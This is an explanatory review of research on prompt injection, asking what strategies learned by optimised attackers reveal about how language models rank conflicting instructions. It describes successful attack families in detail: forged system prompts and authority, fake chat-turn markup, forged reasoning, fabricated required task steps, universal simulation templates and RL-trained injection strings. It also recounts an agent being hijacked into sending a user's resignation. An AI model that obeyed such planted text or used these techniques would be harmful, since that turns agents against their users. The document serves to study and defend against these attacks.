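# What learned attack strategies reveal about a language model's instruction priorities

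## What are instruction priorities, and what is an optimised attacker?

A large language model's instruction priorities are the order of authority it actually applies when instructions from different sources conflict. Developers train models to follow an intended order, called the instruction hierarchy, but the order a model applies can differ. The hierarchy usually puts the application builder's standing instructions at the top and text from outside sources at the bottom. An optimised attacker is a search procedure or a trained model that repeatedly attacks a target and uses feedback on the results to improve. People competing for a prize can also play this role. Since such an attacker keeps whatever works, a pattern that recurs in its attacks (a learned strategy) is a clue to what the target treats as authority. The clue is indirect because the pattern also depends on what feedback the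 attacker had.

### One stream of text, several roles

A chat model takes its input as one long sequence of word fragments called tokens. That sequence can include the operator's instructions, the user's question, a web page and the model's own earlier reasoning. Software around the model inserts special tokens called role tags, which mark where each piece of text begins and ends and which source it belongs to.

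Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, distinguish five roles. System text comes from the application's builder and sets rules and limits. User text carries requests and may come from an adversary. Assistant text is the model's own reply. Reasoning text is the chain of thought that many models write before they answer, and the model is supposed to trust it and act on its conclusions in later text. Tool text is material such as a search result or a file, which the model should use as information and never follow as instructions. The roles began as a way to get an answer from early models instead of a continuation of the question, rather than as a security design. Users typed labels like "User:" and "Assistant:" by hand, and developers later replaced the labels with formal tags.

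An outsider normally cannot write a real tag. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a well-written software library keeps every message inside its own type. But the outsider can write text that resembles a tag or sounds like another role.

### The instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed an explicit ranking of the roles. They argued that models often gave the builder's system prompt no more weight than text from strangers, and compared this to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. Their ranking puts system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, and tool outputs last.

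A model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones. Wallace and colleagues call such instructions aligned, and call instructions misaligned if they oppose the higher-ranked ones or are unrelated to them. For example, if the system prompt sets up a car salesman bot, the bot should speak Spanish when a user asks it to, but should not obey a user's order to sell a car for a dollar. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction if it can, and refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed. For simplicity, Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in web pages and tool results as misaligned.

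That simplification is awkward for an agent whose job is to answer email, since an email is full of requests. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, give a formal version that copes with it. Each message m has a privilege level ℓ(m), and the levels have a strict order:

sys ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool

A context C is the list of messages so far, in order of time. Given that context, each message has an instruction component (the behaviour it asks for, which may be empty) and a data component (content to process without acting on it). Write I(C) for the set of all non-empty instruction components, each with the privilege of its source. The active instructions are then

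A(C) = I(C) − { i ∈ I(C) : some j ∈ I(C) has ℓ(j) ≻ ℓ(i) and conflicts with i }

An instruction stays active unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. The conflict can be with an explicit prohibition or with the unstated requirement that actions stay within what the higher-ranked parties authorised.

Their example is an assistant whose system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the company. An outsider's email asks when the next model will come out. If the user wants a summary of new mail, the email is pure data, I(C) holds only the system rule and the user's request, and the assistant reports that somebody asked about a release date. If the user wants replies sent, the email carries a tool-level directive to tell the sender the date. That directive conflicts with the system rule and is excluded from A(C), so a correct assistant replies without the date. The definition also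 handles a more harmful variant, in which the email asks for the whole inbox when the user wanted only a summary. No rule mentions forwarding mail, but nobody above tool level authorised it, so the scope requirement excludes the directive.

Under this definition, two instructions at the same level never cancel each other, so it can't resolve a contradiction within a system prompt. The number of levels isn't settled either. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the company's current order as four levels, system, developer, user and tool, while *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five.

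All of these are intended orders. To find the order a model actually applies, researchers give it two conflicting instructions and see which one it follows. Kariyappa and Suh gave the open model Gemma-4-31B-IT a system prompt that demanded English and a final message that asked for French. The model followed the system prompt 61.7% of the time when there was one harmless exchange in between, and never when there were eight. The tags and the conflict were the same throughout, which is reason enough to treat "instruction priorities" and "instruction hierarchy" as separate terms.

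### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text from a low-authority source that gets a model to treat it as an instruction from a higher-authority source. In a direct injection, the user supplies the text to override the system prompt. In an indirect injection, a third party plants the text in something the model will read, such as a web page or a code comment, and the victim is usually the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a planted message leads an email agent to mark a contract deadline as read, so the user misses it.

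A jailbreak instead targets the safety behaviour that training put into the model. As Wallace and colleagues noted in 2024, it often doesn't conflict with any earlier instruction. Somebody who presents a dangerous question as research for a spy novel, for example, isn't impersonating anyone. If the attempt works, we learn something about refusal training but very little about whose instructions the model follows.

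Researchers draw the line between jailbreaks and prompt injection differently. Chen and colleagues exclude every attack by a malicious user from prompt injection. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, also classify attacks by who attacks whom, with the user working against the model's designer in a jailbreak and an outsider working against the user in an injection. Ye and colleagues classify by impersonation, so a chat message that imitates a system prompt or fakes an earlier reply by the assistant counts as prompt injection, even though many people would call it a jailbreak. The impersonation test is the useful one for questions about role and authority.

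### Three kinds of defended model

Hierarchy training gives a model conflicting instructions from different roles and rewards the answer that obeys the higher role. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond as though misaligned text were absent, and reported a 63% improvement in defence against attempts to extract the system prompt. OpenAI's 2026 version uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on conflicts simple enough for a short script to grade. A small GPT-5 model's score rose from 0.83 to 0.95 on an internal test of conflicts between developer and user, but stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer.

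Preference training shows the model pairs of answers to the same injected input and trains it to prefer the one that ignores the injection. Chen and colleagues, who also give untrusted text its own role, found a flaw in an earlier method called SecAlign. It always put the practice injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, mostly regardless of its source and even when it came from the user. Because of this rule, no attacks succeeded against a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents, but the model completed only 15.5% of its legitimate tasks. When they varied the injection's position in training, the model completed 84.5% of its tasks and 1.9% of attacks succeeded, compared with 14.7% for the undefended model.

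The remaining approach changes the architecture to mark data tokens. Normally, a word enters the model as the same vector whether it appears in an instruction or a document. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the vectors of data tokens by a fixed amount, so the distinction is available from the first layer. This cut attack success on one benchmark of injections in text from 14.7% to 4.9%, averaged across models, without any attack examples in training. An older method that adds a learned offset to the vectors did little better than ordinary tags.

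### Four kinds of optimised attacker

Testing a defence only against a fixed list of old attacks makes it look stronger than it is. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences that reword or mark up the prompt. Attacks from a standard list had success rates as low as 1%, but an adaptive search raised the rate above 95%. They broke twelve published defences, most of them with success rates over 90%. The attackers in this literature differ mainly in what they can see.

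Token search edits a string piece by piece, guided by feedback from the target model. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the probability that the target will begin its reply by agreeing, along with gradients that estimate how each possible edit would change that probability. This feedback is detailed, but getting it requires access to the model's weights.

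Reinforcement learning can train one language model to write attacks on another. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) gave its basic attacker a single bit of feedback per attempt: 1 if the target carried out the planted action and 0 otherwise. Against a well-defended target, nearly every early attempt scores 0, so the attacker has little to learn from. With refinements, the method still reached attack success rates of 98% against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5.

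Self-play trains an attacker and defenders together, so each side faces stronger opponents as the other improves. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained this way. The attacker can try an attack on the defender before submitting it, and sometimes sees everything the defender did in response, often with the probabilities of individual tokens. The defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, which may or may not teach it whom to trust.

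The last kind of optimised attacker is a person competing for prizes. Dziemian and colleagues ran a contest with a $40,000 prize pool and 464 participants. Entrants saw the conversation up to the point of attack and the exact action they had to cause, read the agent's response, and revised their attack before submitting it for judging. They could also reuse a trick that had worked on one model against the next.

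That last habit matters for transfer, the success of an attack on a model it was not optimised against. The same attacker can transfer well to one model and almost never to another. The attacker that Wen and colleagues trained against GPT-4o succeeded 70% of the time on the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model and 1% of the time on GPT-5.

### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the target does what the attacker wanted. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% for the most resistant of thirteen models to 8.5% for the least resistant. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent's final reply also hid what had happened, which lowers the rates.

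In one of their tests, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI use the same name for a different measure, the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds. The two measures can give very different results. An attack that works once in fifty tries has a rate of 2% on the first measure, but with a hundred independent tries per case, it would succeed at least once in about 87% of cases. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the public announcement of the same system, reports that the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human attackers. Neither number should be compared with the contest's 0.5% to 8.5%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published claims about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparisons of this sort.

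### Looking inside the model

Success rates show that an attack works, but not why. To find out why, researchers study activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Each token has a list of these numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B. Each layer takes the list as input and adds its result to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens before it and copies in a weighted mixture of their information. A sentence in a web page can affect the model's next action only through attention heads, so some experiments deliberately restrict this flow of information.

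A linear probe is a simple formula that reads a property off a model's activations. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, write it as f̂ = Wᵀa + b, where a is the list of activations, W a set of weights and b a constant. The weights pick out a direction in the space of activations. The role probes of Ye and colleagues use the same idea to read off which role a token belongs to. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, to see whether its behaviour changes. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that directions found by probes have also been used for steering.

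A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), urges care about drawing conclusions from presence alone. Emneby and colleagues demonstrate the problem clearly with probes fitted to Llama-2-7B for the birth years of named people. To test each probe's direction, they took the activation for a person born in, for example, the 1920s, replaced its component along that direction with the value for someone born in the 1980s, and checked whether the predicted decade moved. The ordinary least squares probe had the best fit, but the error after the swap was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted the birth years less well, yet swapping along its direction roughly halved the error, to 7.1.

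The cause is how least squares sets its weights. Along each independent direction of variation, the weight is the activations' covariance with the target divided by their variance. Where the activations hardly vary, the divisor is tiny, so a slight accidental correlation produces a huge weight. Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored the Llama probes on the same 8,000 prompts, so overfitting may explain part of the excellent fit. But they got the same split in a toy model where their data covered every possible sequence of up to eight tokens, which left no sampling noise to fit.

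Another test is to delete the information a probe found and then measure the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that, in earlier work using this test, how accurately a probe read a property was a poor guide to how much the task depended on it. Steering tests whether the model uses the information by adding a signal instead, but a strong enough signal can put the activations in a state that no ordinary text would produce. The swap avoids this, at least along the direction being tested, because it inserts a value the model computed for another input.

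## What strategies do optimised attackers converge on?

When researchers sort successful attacks, many of the recurring strategies imitate one of four things: a more authoritative speaker, an earlier turn of the conversation, the model's own reasoning, or a required step of the task. Each imitation suggests a different hypothesis about what the target model treats as authority. The most detailed evidence comes from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran and from a library of strategies that an automated attacker compiled. The two sources rank the strategies quite differently, partly because one measures success rates and the other counts successes.

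### The 27 strategies of the 2026 competition

The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that call tools, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. In each, the entrant controlled a fixed part of one outside source, such as an email or a code comment. The thirteen target models came from nine companies. The organisers turned off reasoning for all of them except Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to keep the comparison fair, since some models don't have it.

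A language model tagged each submitted attack with up to eight strategies, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. An algorithm grouped these by meaning into nearly 1,000 clusters, and a second language model reduced the clusters to a short list. The researchers then settled on 27 strategies by hand. They labelled every attempt, including the failures, with the strategies it used (about four each) and ranked the strategies by how often attempts with each label succeeded.

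Forged reasoning succeeded most often, in 4.3% of attempts. Telling the model to stop thinking critically (4.1%), promising rewards or threatening punishment (4.0%), and faking the markup that separates messages (4.0%) came next. Redefining words (1.9%), switching languages (1.9%) and emotional appeals (1.6%) succeeded least often. The other twenty strategies fell between 3.0% and 3.9%. Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, so the top strategy did only about a third better than average.

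The exact order of the strategies' success rates is not very reliable. Each attempt has four labels, so a single success raises the rates of four strategies. The rate for a very common label also can't be far from the average. For example, impersonating an authority or the user appears in 41% of attempts and has a rate of 3.4%. The 50 most active entrants produced about 88% of the activity, so a strategy's rate depends partly on which entrants favoured it. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge this bias but did not correct for it because they saw no clearly right way to do so.

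Ranking strategies by rate also doesn't show how many successes involved each one. Based on the published figures, forged reasoning appears in roughly 600 of the 8,648 successes, and impersonation of an authority or the user appears in roughly 3,800.

The ranking of strategies varied by target model. Forged reasoning worked comparatively well against OpenAI's models, Claude models and open-weight models. OpenAI's models and Claude were also especially susceptible to fake markup, while the open-weight models were more susceptible to strategies that ranked lower overall. This may be because OpenAI and Anthropic have trained their models against the cruder approaches, so the attacks that still work are those that forge a format. But the Claude figures rest on few successes, with about 60 of roughly 12,000 attempts (0.5%) succeeding against Claude Opus 4.5.

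The order changed again when the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Fake markup, fake messages and tool calls written out in the planted text each succeeded about 30% of the time, and forged reasoning succeeded 27% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that forged reasoning may have become less successful because models expect their reasoning in different formats. Most of the rerun attacks came from the weaker models, so the results are less informative about the stronger ones.

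### A library that an attacker built for itself

*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin et al., 2026) describes PIMiner, a system in which a language model attacks a target in batches. After each batch, another model sorts the successful attacks by the mechanism that made them work, and the attacker consults the resulting library in later batches. The library started empty and grew through attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, in scenarios from AgentDojo and from the competition.

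It ended up with seven strategies. Two of them, Fabricated Procedure Gate (50 examples) and Forged Chat Turn (29), supply about 80% of the stored examples, and none of the others has more than eight. Here are the strategies from both sources that fit the four kinds of imitation:

| Imitated signal | Dziemian and colleagues: success rate (attempts) | Wang and colleagues: stored examples |
|---|---|---|
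| A more authoritative speaker | Fake LLM System Prompt: 3.6% (81,879)<br>Impersonate Authority or User: 3.4% (111,270) | Authenticated-Principal Voice Forge: 8 |
| An earlier turn of the conversation | Fake Syntax and Delimiters: 4.0% (56,603)<br>Fake User and Assistant Messages: 3.7% (56,909) | Forged Chat Turn: 29<br>False-History Forge: 1 |
| The model's own reasoning | Fake Chain of Thought: 4.3% (13,878) | None |
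| A required step of the task | Fake Error State and Recovery Procedure: 3.7% (14,279)<br>Assert Behavior is Necessary for Downstream Benign Goal: 3.1% (41,416) | Fabricated Procedure Gate: 50<br>Appended Output Directive: 1 to 8 |

The examples are spread unevenly across targets. GPT-5-nano accounts for 18 of the 29 forged turns, Claude Haiku 4.5 for 23 of the 50 procedure gates, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for all eight examples of the forged voice. Wang and colleagues conclude that a few strategies work broadly and the rest are specific to one model.

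These are counts of successes, so a strategy that the attacker tries often will build up examples even if it usually fails. The system's design also favours large families, because the attacker sees the stored strategies before it writes and the sorting model is told to file a success under an existing strategy if one fits. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tendency in attackers that learn from reward, which can keep exploiting one successful rewording.

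Still, other attackers did better with the library, so it isn't just a record of one attacker's habits. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used the stored strategies against GPT-4o-mini, which had played no part in building the library, Gemini's success rate rose from 14% to 52%.

### A more authoritative speaker

Attackers were already impersonating the system prompt in an earlier contest in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts, and that over 62,000 of these attempts succeeded. Overriding the system prompt was one of the most common strategies, and variants of it broke all 22 models. Some entrants forged a complete new prompt, and others a small update that added an exception to one rule.

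The simplest hypothesis is that the model treats a text as coming from whatever source the text names. If so, anyone who can write "from the administrator" has the administrator's authority. A narrower hypothesis is that the model does this only when the named source is plausible where the text appears. The forged voice in Wang and colleagues' library fits the narrower hypothesis because it imitates someone already trusted in the session, such as the user.

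Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, found that vulnerability to false authority varies widely between models. They had language models attack one another, with up to fifteen tries per battle. In one scenario, the defender had to decide whether to accept a scientific paper, and the attacker wrote a rebuttal that invoked invented authority. The attacker won 26 of 60 battles against Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of 60 against GPT-5.4 and none of 60 against Claude Opus 4.6. But a model that resists false authority can still be easy to attack in another way. When the attacker instead tried to extract a previous user's secret, Claude lost 30 of 60 battles, GPT-5.4 lost six and Gemini lost three.

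Jain and colleagues then added a paragraph telling the defender to trust the main part of its input over later additions that contradicted it. Successes fell from 13 of 45 to none in the paper scenario, and from 10 of 45 to none in a second scenario with invented authority. The secret still leaked in 18 of 45 battles, as before. The drop in successes suggests the false authority had worked because the model had no firm rule for choosing between conflicting texts. But the experiment put the task instructions and the attacker's text in the same prompt, so role tags could not help the defender tell them apart.

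The same three researchers organised a contest in which teams entered both attackers and defenders, all running on the open model gpt-oss-20b. *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, a post about the contest on their company Lambda's blog, describes one battle over a paper. Polite argument failed, and so did a bare override presented as a system message. An override that gave a plausible reason and named a relevant committee succeeded. The narrower hypothesis predicts this result, but it comes from only one battle. Across the contest, 664 of the 1,433 winning attacks used one of four rhetorical forms, such as inventing a prior approval, that worked in several unrelated scenarios.

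### An earlier turn of the conversation

In this family, the attacker uses ordinary text that resembles role tags to make the tool result appear to end and a new message, usually from the user, appear to begin. The success of these attacks suggests that the model works out where a message ends partly from how the text looks, and that it gives text after the fake boundary the same authority as a real message from the imitated role.

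That may be true of only some models. Most of the library's forged turns worked on GPT-5-nano, but Wang and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5 ignored imitation tags. One of the most common strategies in the 2025 contest was to pretend that a new session had started or that the session's settings had changed. This suggests a slightly different explanation, that the model may treat the old rules as authoritative but expired.

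The library's single False-History Forge example invents a longer exchange in which the assistant has already accepted the request and only has to retry a failed step. This attack may work because the model treats a decision it appears to have made as settled, which wouldn't require it to mistake the attacker for the user.

### The model's own reasoning

Forged reasoning also appears in both contests. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, attackers aimed to make the model treat the request as one it had already evaluated and approved. One hypothesis is that a model accepts text that reads like its own reasoning without the check it would apply to someone else's request.

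The first place in the 2026 ranking is weaker support for this because ten of the thirteen models had reasoning turned off, so they had no genuine thoughts to compete with the forged ones. Dziemian and colleagues say it's unclear whether the strategy would still work on models that do reason. Their only direct comparison combines all strategies. In the rerun, attacks succeeded 30% of the time on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it.

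The second-ranked strategy, telling the model not to think critically, also targets reasoning but doesn't imitate anything. It suggests that checking requests is a behaviour that low-priority text can switch off. If that's right, a model could correctly identify that a request came from a web page and still fail to examine it.

### A required step of the task

The largest family in the library presents the attacker's action as a step the agent must complete before it can finish the user's task. For instance, the attacker might claim that a website requires an extra form before it accepts a booking. The attacker describes the procedure, and the user's own request gives the agent a reason to follow it. This suggests that models don't treat text framed as task state (what has happened so far and what must happen next) as an outside instruction at all.

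If so, the mistake is about scope. The model could rank its sources correctly and still treat the user's booking request as authorising everything the booking needed. Kariyappa and Suh's definition still excludes the planted step, because nobody above tool level asked for it. But to apply that definition, the model has to detect that the step isn't part of the task, and the role tag alone isn't enough for that, because a legitimate web page also explains what to do next.

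Attacks in the 2025 contest also succeeded most often when they used text from the role that should have the least authority. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that attempts to cause a forbidden action succeeded in 36.8% of sessions when the attack came through outside data and 4.2% when it came through the chat. The two routes involved different scenarios, though, and refusal training also makes a model less likely to comply when a user asks for something forbidden.

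In the 2026 competition, by contrast, claiming that the action was necessary for the user's goal had one of the lowest success rates, at 3.1%. The findings differ partly because a strategy that is used often can produce many successes even if its success rate is low. The choice of scenarios may also contribute. Dziemian and colleagues made every harmful action resemble what the agent was already doing, such as marking an email as read while sorting the inbox, and such actions are easy to pass off as routine steps. Wang and colleagues took about half their training cases from the same set, so some of the 50 examples may reflect the scenarios as much as the models.

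### Attacks that claim no authority

Two of the library's strategies don't fit any of the four groups. Entity Data Poisoning hides the attacker's content in information that the user asked for, so the model passes it on as part of a correct answer. Authority-Shed Docstring, for which the library has only one example, presents the harmful action as ordinary code documentation and removes every sign that anyone is giving an order. Several attacks that relied on claims of authority had failed on Claude Haiku 4.5 before this one worked. One reading is that training had taught the model to treat claims of authority as suspect, but not to check who wanted the action.

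Plain questions also work. In the gpt-oss-20b contest, 222 of the winning attacks were under about 100 characters long, and many just asked for something under a reasonable pretext. These short attacks won in 17 of the 21 scenarios. Their success shows how willing the target is to disclose information or approve requests, but it is little evidence of whom the target obeys.

Lambda also reports that about 9% of winning attacks had a nearly identical version that failed, sometimes with only one word changed. Attacks that belong to the same family and imitate the same signal can therefore have opposite results, so any hypothesis drawn from a family has to allow for the model being quite sensitive to wording unrelated to authority.

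### Universal and multi-step patterns

Dziemian and colleagues also found five groups of near-identical successful attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group contains 63 attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. These attacks describe the conversation as a simulation and add a fake control panel. This is an extreme case of claiming a more authoritative speaker, since whoever runs the simulation would outrank both the system prompt and the user. CAISI, a US government centre that helped with the analysis, suggests in its summary, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, that universal attacks may exploit a weakness in instruction-following that many models share.

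However, one person wrote all 63. Four of the five groups each came from a single entrant, so they show how widely one template works but provide little evidence of whether independent attackers converge on it. How attacks transferred between models is better evidence of shared weaknesses. The 44 attacks in the rerun that had originally broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, whereas none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus.

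An attack pattern that works across different tasks and models need not be meaningful. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) describes AutoInject, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write short strings that are added to the end of a fixed, human-written attack message. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded in 58% of AgentDojo's 949 test cases, compared with 23.6% for the best human-written template. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, it succeeded in 21.9% of 32 hard cases, compared with 3.1%, or one case, for the best template. Several of the learned strings were variations on the same near-nonsense phrase, built around a religious word. The most successful variant worked in 70 of the 949 cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash and two on GPT-5-nano.

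Chen, Zhang and Tramèr speculate that formal religious language goes along with compliance in training data, which could explain why the phrase would affect the models. But they also say that the phrase may have come from the examples in AutoInject's own prompt. It isn't clear that the phrase helped, because they describe the fixed message in one place as AgentDojo's plain instruction and in another as its longer template, in which the sender poses as the user. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the plain instruction alone succeeds 0.5% of the time and the longer template 23.6%. A rate of 70 in 949, or 7.4%, is much higher than the plain instruction's and much lower than the template's. If the message was the longer template, the researchers supplied the imitation of the user, so AutoInject didn't have to discover it.

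Most of these attacks aim at a single wrong action. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the company's browser agent. This attacker can steer the agent through harmful workflows of tens or even hundreds of steps. In the published demonstration, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent finds a planted email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply.

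OpenAI says that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports, but it doesn't list or count them, so they can't be placed among the four groups. The length of the workflows also suggests the hypothesis that once an agent has accepted the attacker's goal, it may treat that goal as its current task and each later step as a continuation of its own work. The attacker would then need to imitate authority only at the start.

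## How much of the convergence comes from the attacker rather than the model?

The hypotheses in the previous section all depend on the inference that if optimised attackers keep arriving at a strategy, the target gives authority to whatever that strategy imitates. Three other things could produce the same convergence. The attacker is often a language model itself, and it may write the same way whatever the target. The test environment or its grader may favour a strategy for reasons unrelated to the target's priorities. Or the target may have a general weakness, such as carrying out any clearly worded request, which the strategy exploits without relying on anyone's authority.

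The RL-Hammer attacker is a good case for comparing these explanations because Wen and colleagues applied the same method to a series of targets and tested each resulting attacker on ten models.

### What RL-Hammer's attackers learned

RL-Hammer trains an attacker that starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model. The attacker receives a goal, such as unlocking the user's front door, and rewrites it as a message that will appear in a tool's output. The goals come from InjecAgent, a benchmark of tool-using agents, and a program checks whether the target model makes the right tool call with the right details. Because the attacker almost never succeeds against a robust target at first, it trains simultaneously on an easy target, the same Llama model it started from, and gets partial credit for beating only one of the two.

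Separate training runs produced attackers with opposite tones. One became polite and deferential, and another became commanding and told the model to abandon its original task. Wen and colleagues describe both as highly effective, though they give no separate success rates. If both work, neither tone can be necessary, but someone who had seen only one of the attackers might have concluded that the target yields to courtesy or to authority. Both attacks state the request plainly and tell the model what its next reply should do, which is a better candidate explanation for their success. Wen and colleagues don't say which target each example came from, so the tones may partly reflect different models, but they also report that changing only the random seed can lead to a different strategy.

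Within a single run, the attacker writes nearly the same thing every time. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, rated 96% of the attacks it compared as using the same strategy. Wen and colleagues then rewarded the attacker for diversity, measured by wording, meaning or the judge's verdict. Measured similarity fell sharply, and the success rate stayed at 97% or higher. But when they read the attacks, they found the same core message with different capitalisation, slightly different wording or an irrelevant question at the start.

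The judge did not detect this. When the attackers were rewarded for differences in meaning, it rated only 1% of their attacks as sharing a strategy. This is a reason for caution about the strategy counts in the previous section, which also relied on language models to label attacks, although RL-Hammer's attackers had a direct incentive to make their attacks look varied.

RL-Hammer's attacks also read like normal prose, although nothing in the training rewarded fluency. Wen and colleagues attribute the fluency to the starting model, which already wrote that way. The targets don't require fluent text. Token search, which tends to produce strings that no person would write, succeeded 21% of the time on Meta-SecAlign-8B, where the bare request never succeeded.

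### Habits that researchers build in

An attacker's strategies come partly from its instructions. In their instructions, Wen and colleagues suggest that the attacker add some encouraging text before and after the goal. The polite attack has exactly this structure, with wording the attacker found. Its opening and closing are fixed, and the researchers note that one could reuse them without the attacker.

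In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker a strategy as well as a structure. For 13 of their benchmarks, they told it to present the planted task as an official and newly necessary step in the user's task. After training, the attacker succeeded in 87% of single attempts against Meta-SecAlign-8B. So the required-step strategy works on that model, but the result isn't evidence that attackers discover it on their own. A required-step strategy is also the largest family in the library from *Agent Against Agent*, but the same four researchers wrote that paper, so the two papers aren't independent discoveries of the strategy.

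The feedback used to train an attacker can also favor text that sounds authoritative. AutoInject, the system that produced the near-nonsense religious phrase, uses a second model to compare each attempt with the best one so far, which gives the attacker something to learn from when every attempt fails. According to Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, an attempt scores higher if it more plausibly mimics system instructions, even if neither attempt worked. The attacker can therefore be rewarded for sounding official before official-sounding text has had any effect on the target. Removing this feedback lowered the success rate on GPT-5-nano's banking tasks from 36.6% to 25.0%. But a tendency to imitate the system prompt could have come from how the second model scores attempts rather than from how the target responds.

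Other attackers start from human examples. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes one that is given samples from a small hand-written pool and penalised during training for moving far from its starting model. Both choices make familiar strategies more likely to reappear.

Luck early in training also contributes to convergence. Yin, Geng and colleagues explain that when successes are rare, standard reinforcement learning strengthens the few that happen to occur until the attacker stops exploring. They changed only the learning method, keeping the target, starting model, instructions and training data the same. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, the average success rate was 5% with standard reinforcement learning, 48% with RL-Hammer's method and 87% with their own, which rewards exploration when successes are scarce. When He and colleagues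 ran RL-Hammer against the small open model Qwen3-4B, the attacks similarly concentrated on two templates, both of which apparently match hand-written attacks that come with AgentDojo.

### Quirks of the test and its grader

InjecAgent gives the agent only the tool the user's task needs and the tool the attacker wants it to call. Wen and colleagues call this a kind of worst case. On AgentDojo, where the agent has all the environment's tools, their method succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 98% on InjecAgent.

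But the attack's 51% success rate on GPT-4o is closer to the maximum than it looks, because the model completed only 63% of the attacker's requests when Wen and colleagues gave them as genuine user instructions. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack succeeded 26% of the time and genuine instructions succeeded 40% of the time. The attacks therefore did about four-fifths as well as genuine instructions on GPT-4o and about two-thirds as well on Claude. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo includes this kind of baseline. Without it, a task that the agent can't perform looks like an instruction that the agent refused to obey.

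A test can also make an attack look stronger than it is. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo case in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted text has replaced the bill's details, so the agent can no longer do what the user wanted. If it follows the planted text, it may be acting on the only usable request in the file rather than ranking that request above the user's.

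*Render Before Reading* (2026) found that no attack succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default prompt, but the records showed that the model often put off financial actions whose details were incomplete. The paper then used a system prompt telling the model that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr encountered the same delays, which broke a test that expects the agent to act at once. A success rate of zero in such a test may reflect caution about vague requests from anyone, including the user.

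The definition of success can also favour a strategy. In the version of RL-Hammer that He and colleagues describe, an attack earns a reward only if the agent completes both the attacker's task and the user's. An attack that cancels the user's task therefore earns nothing, even if the agent obeys it, whereas one that adds a required step can earn the reward because it leaves the user's task in place. This would push an attacker towards required steps even if the target were equally vulnerable to both strategies.

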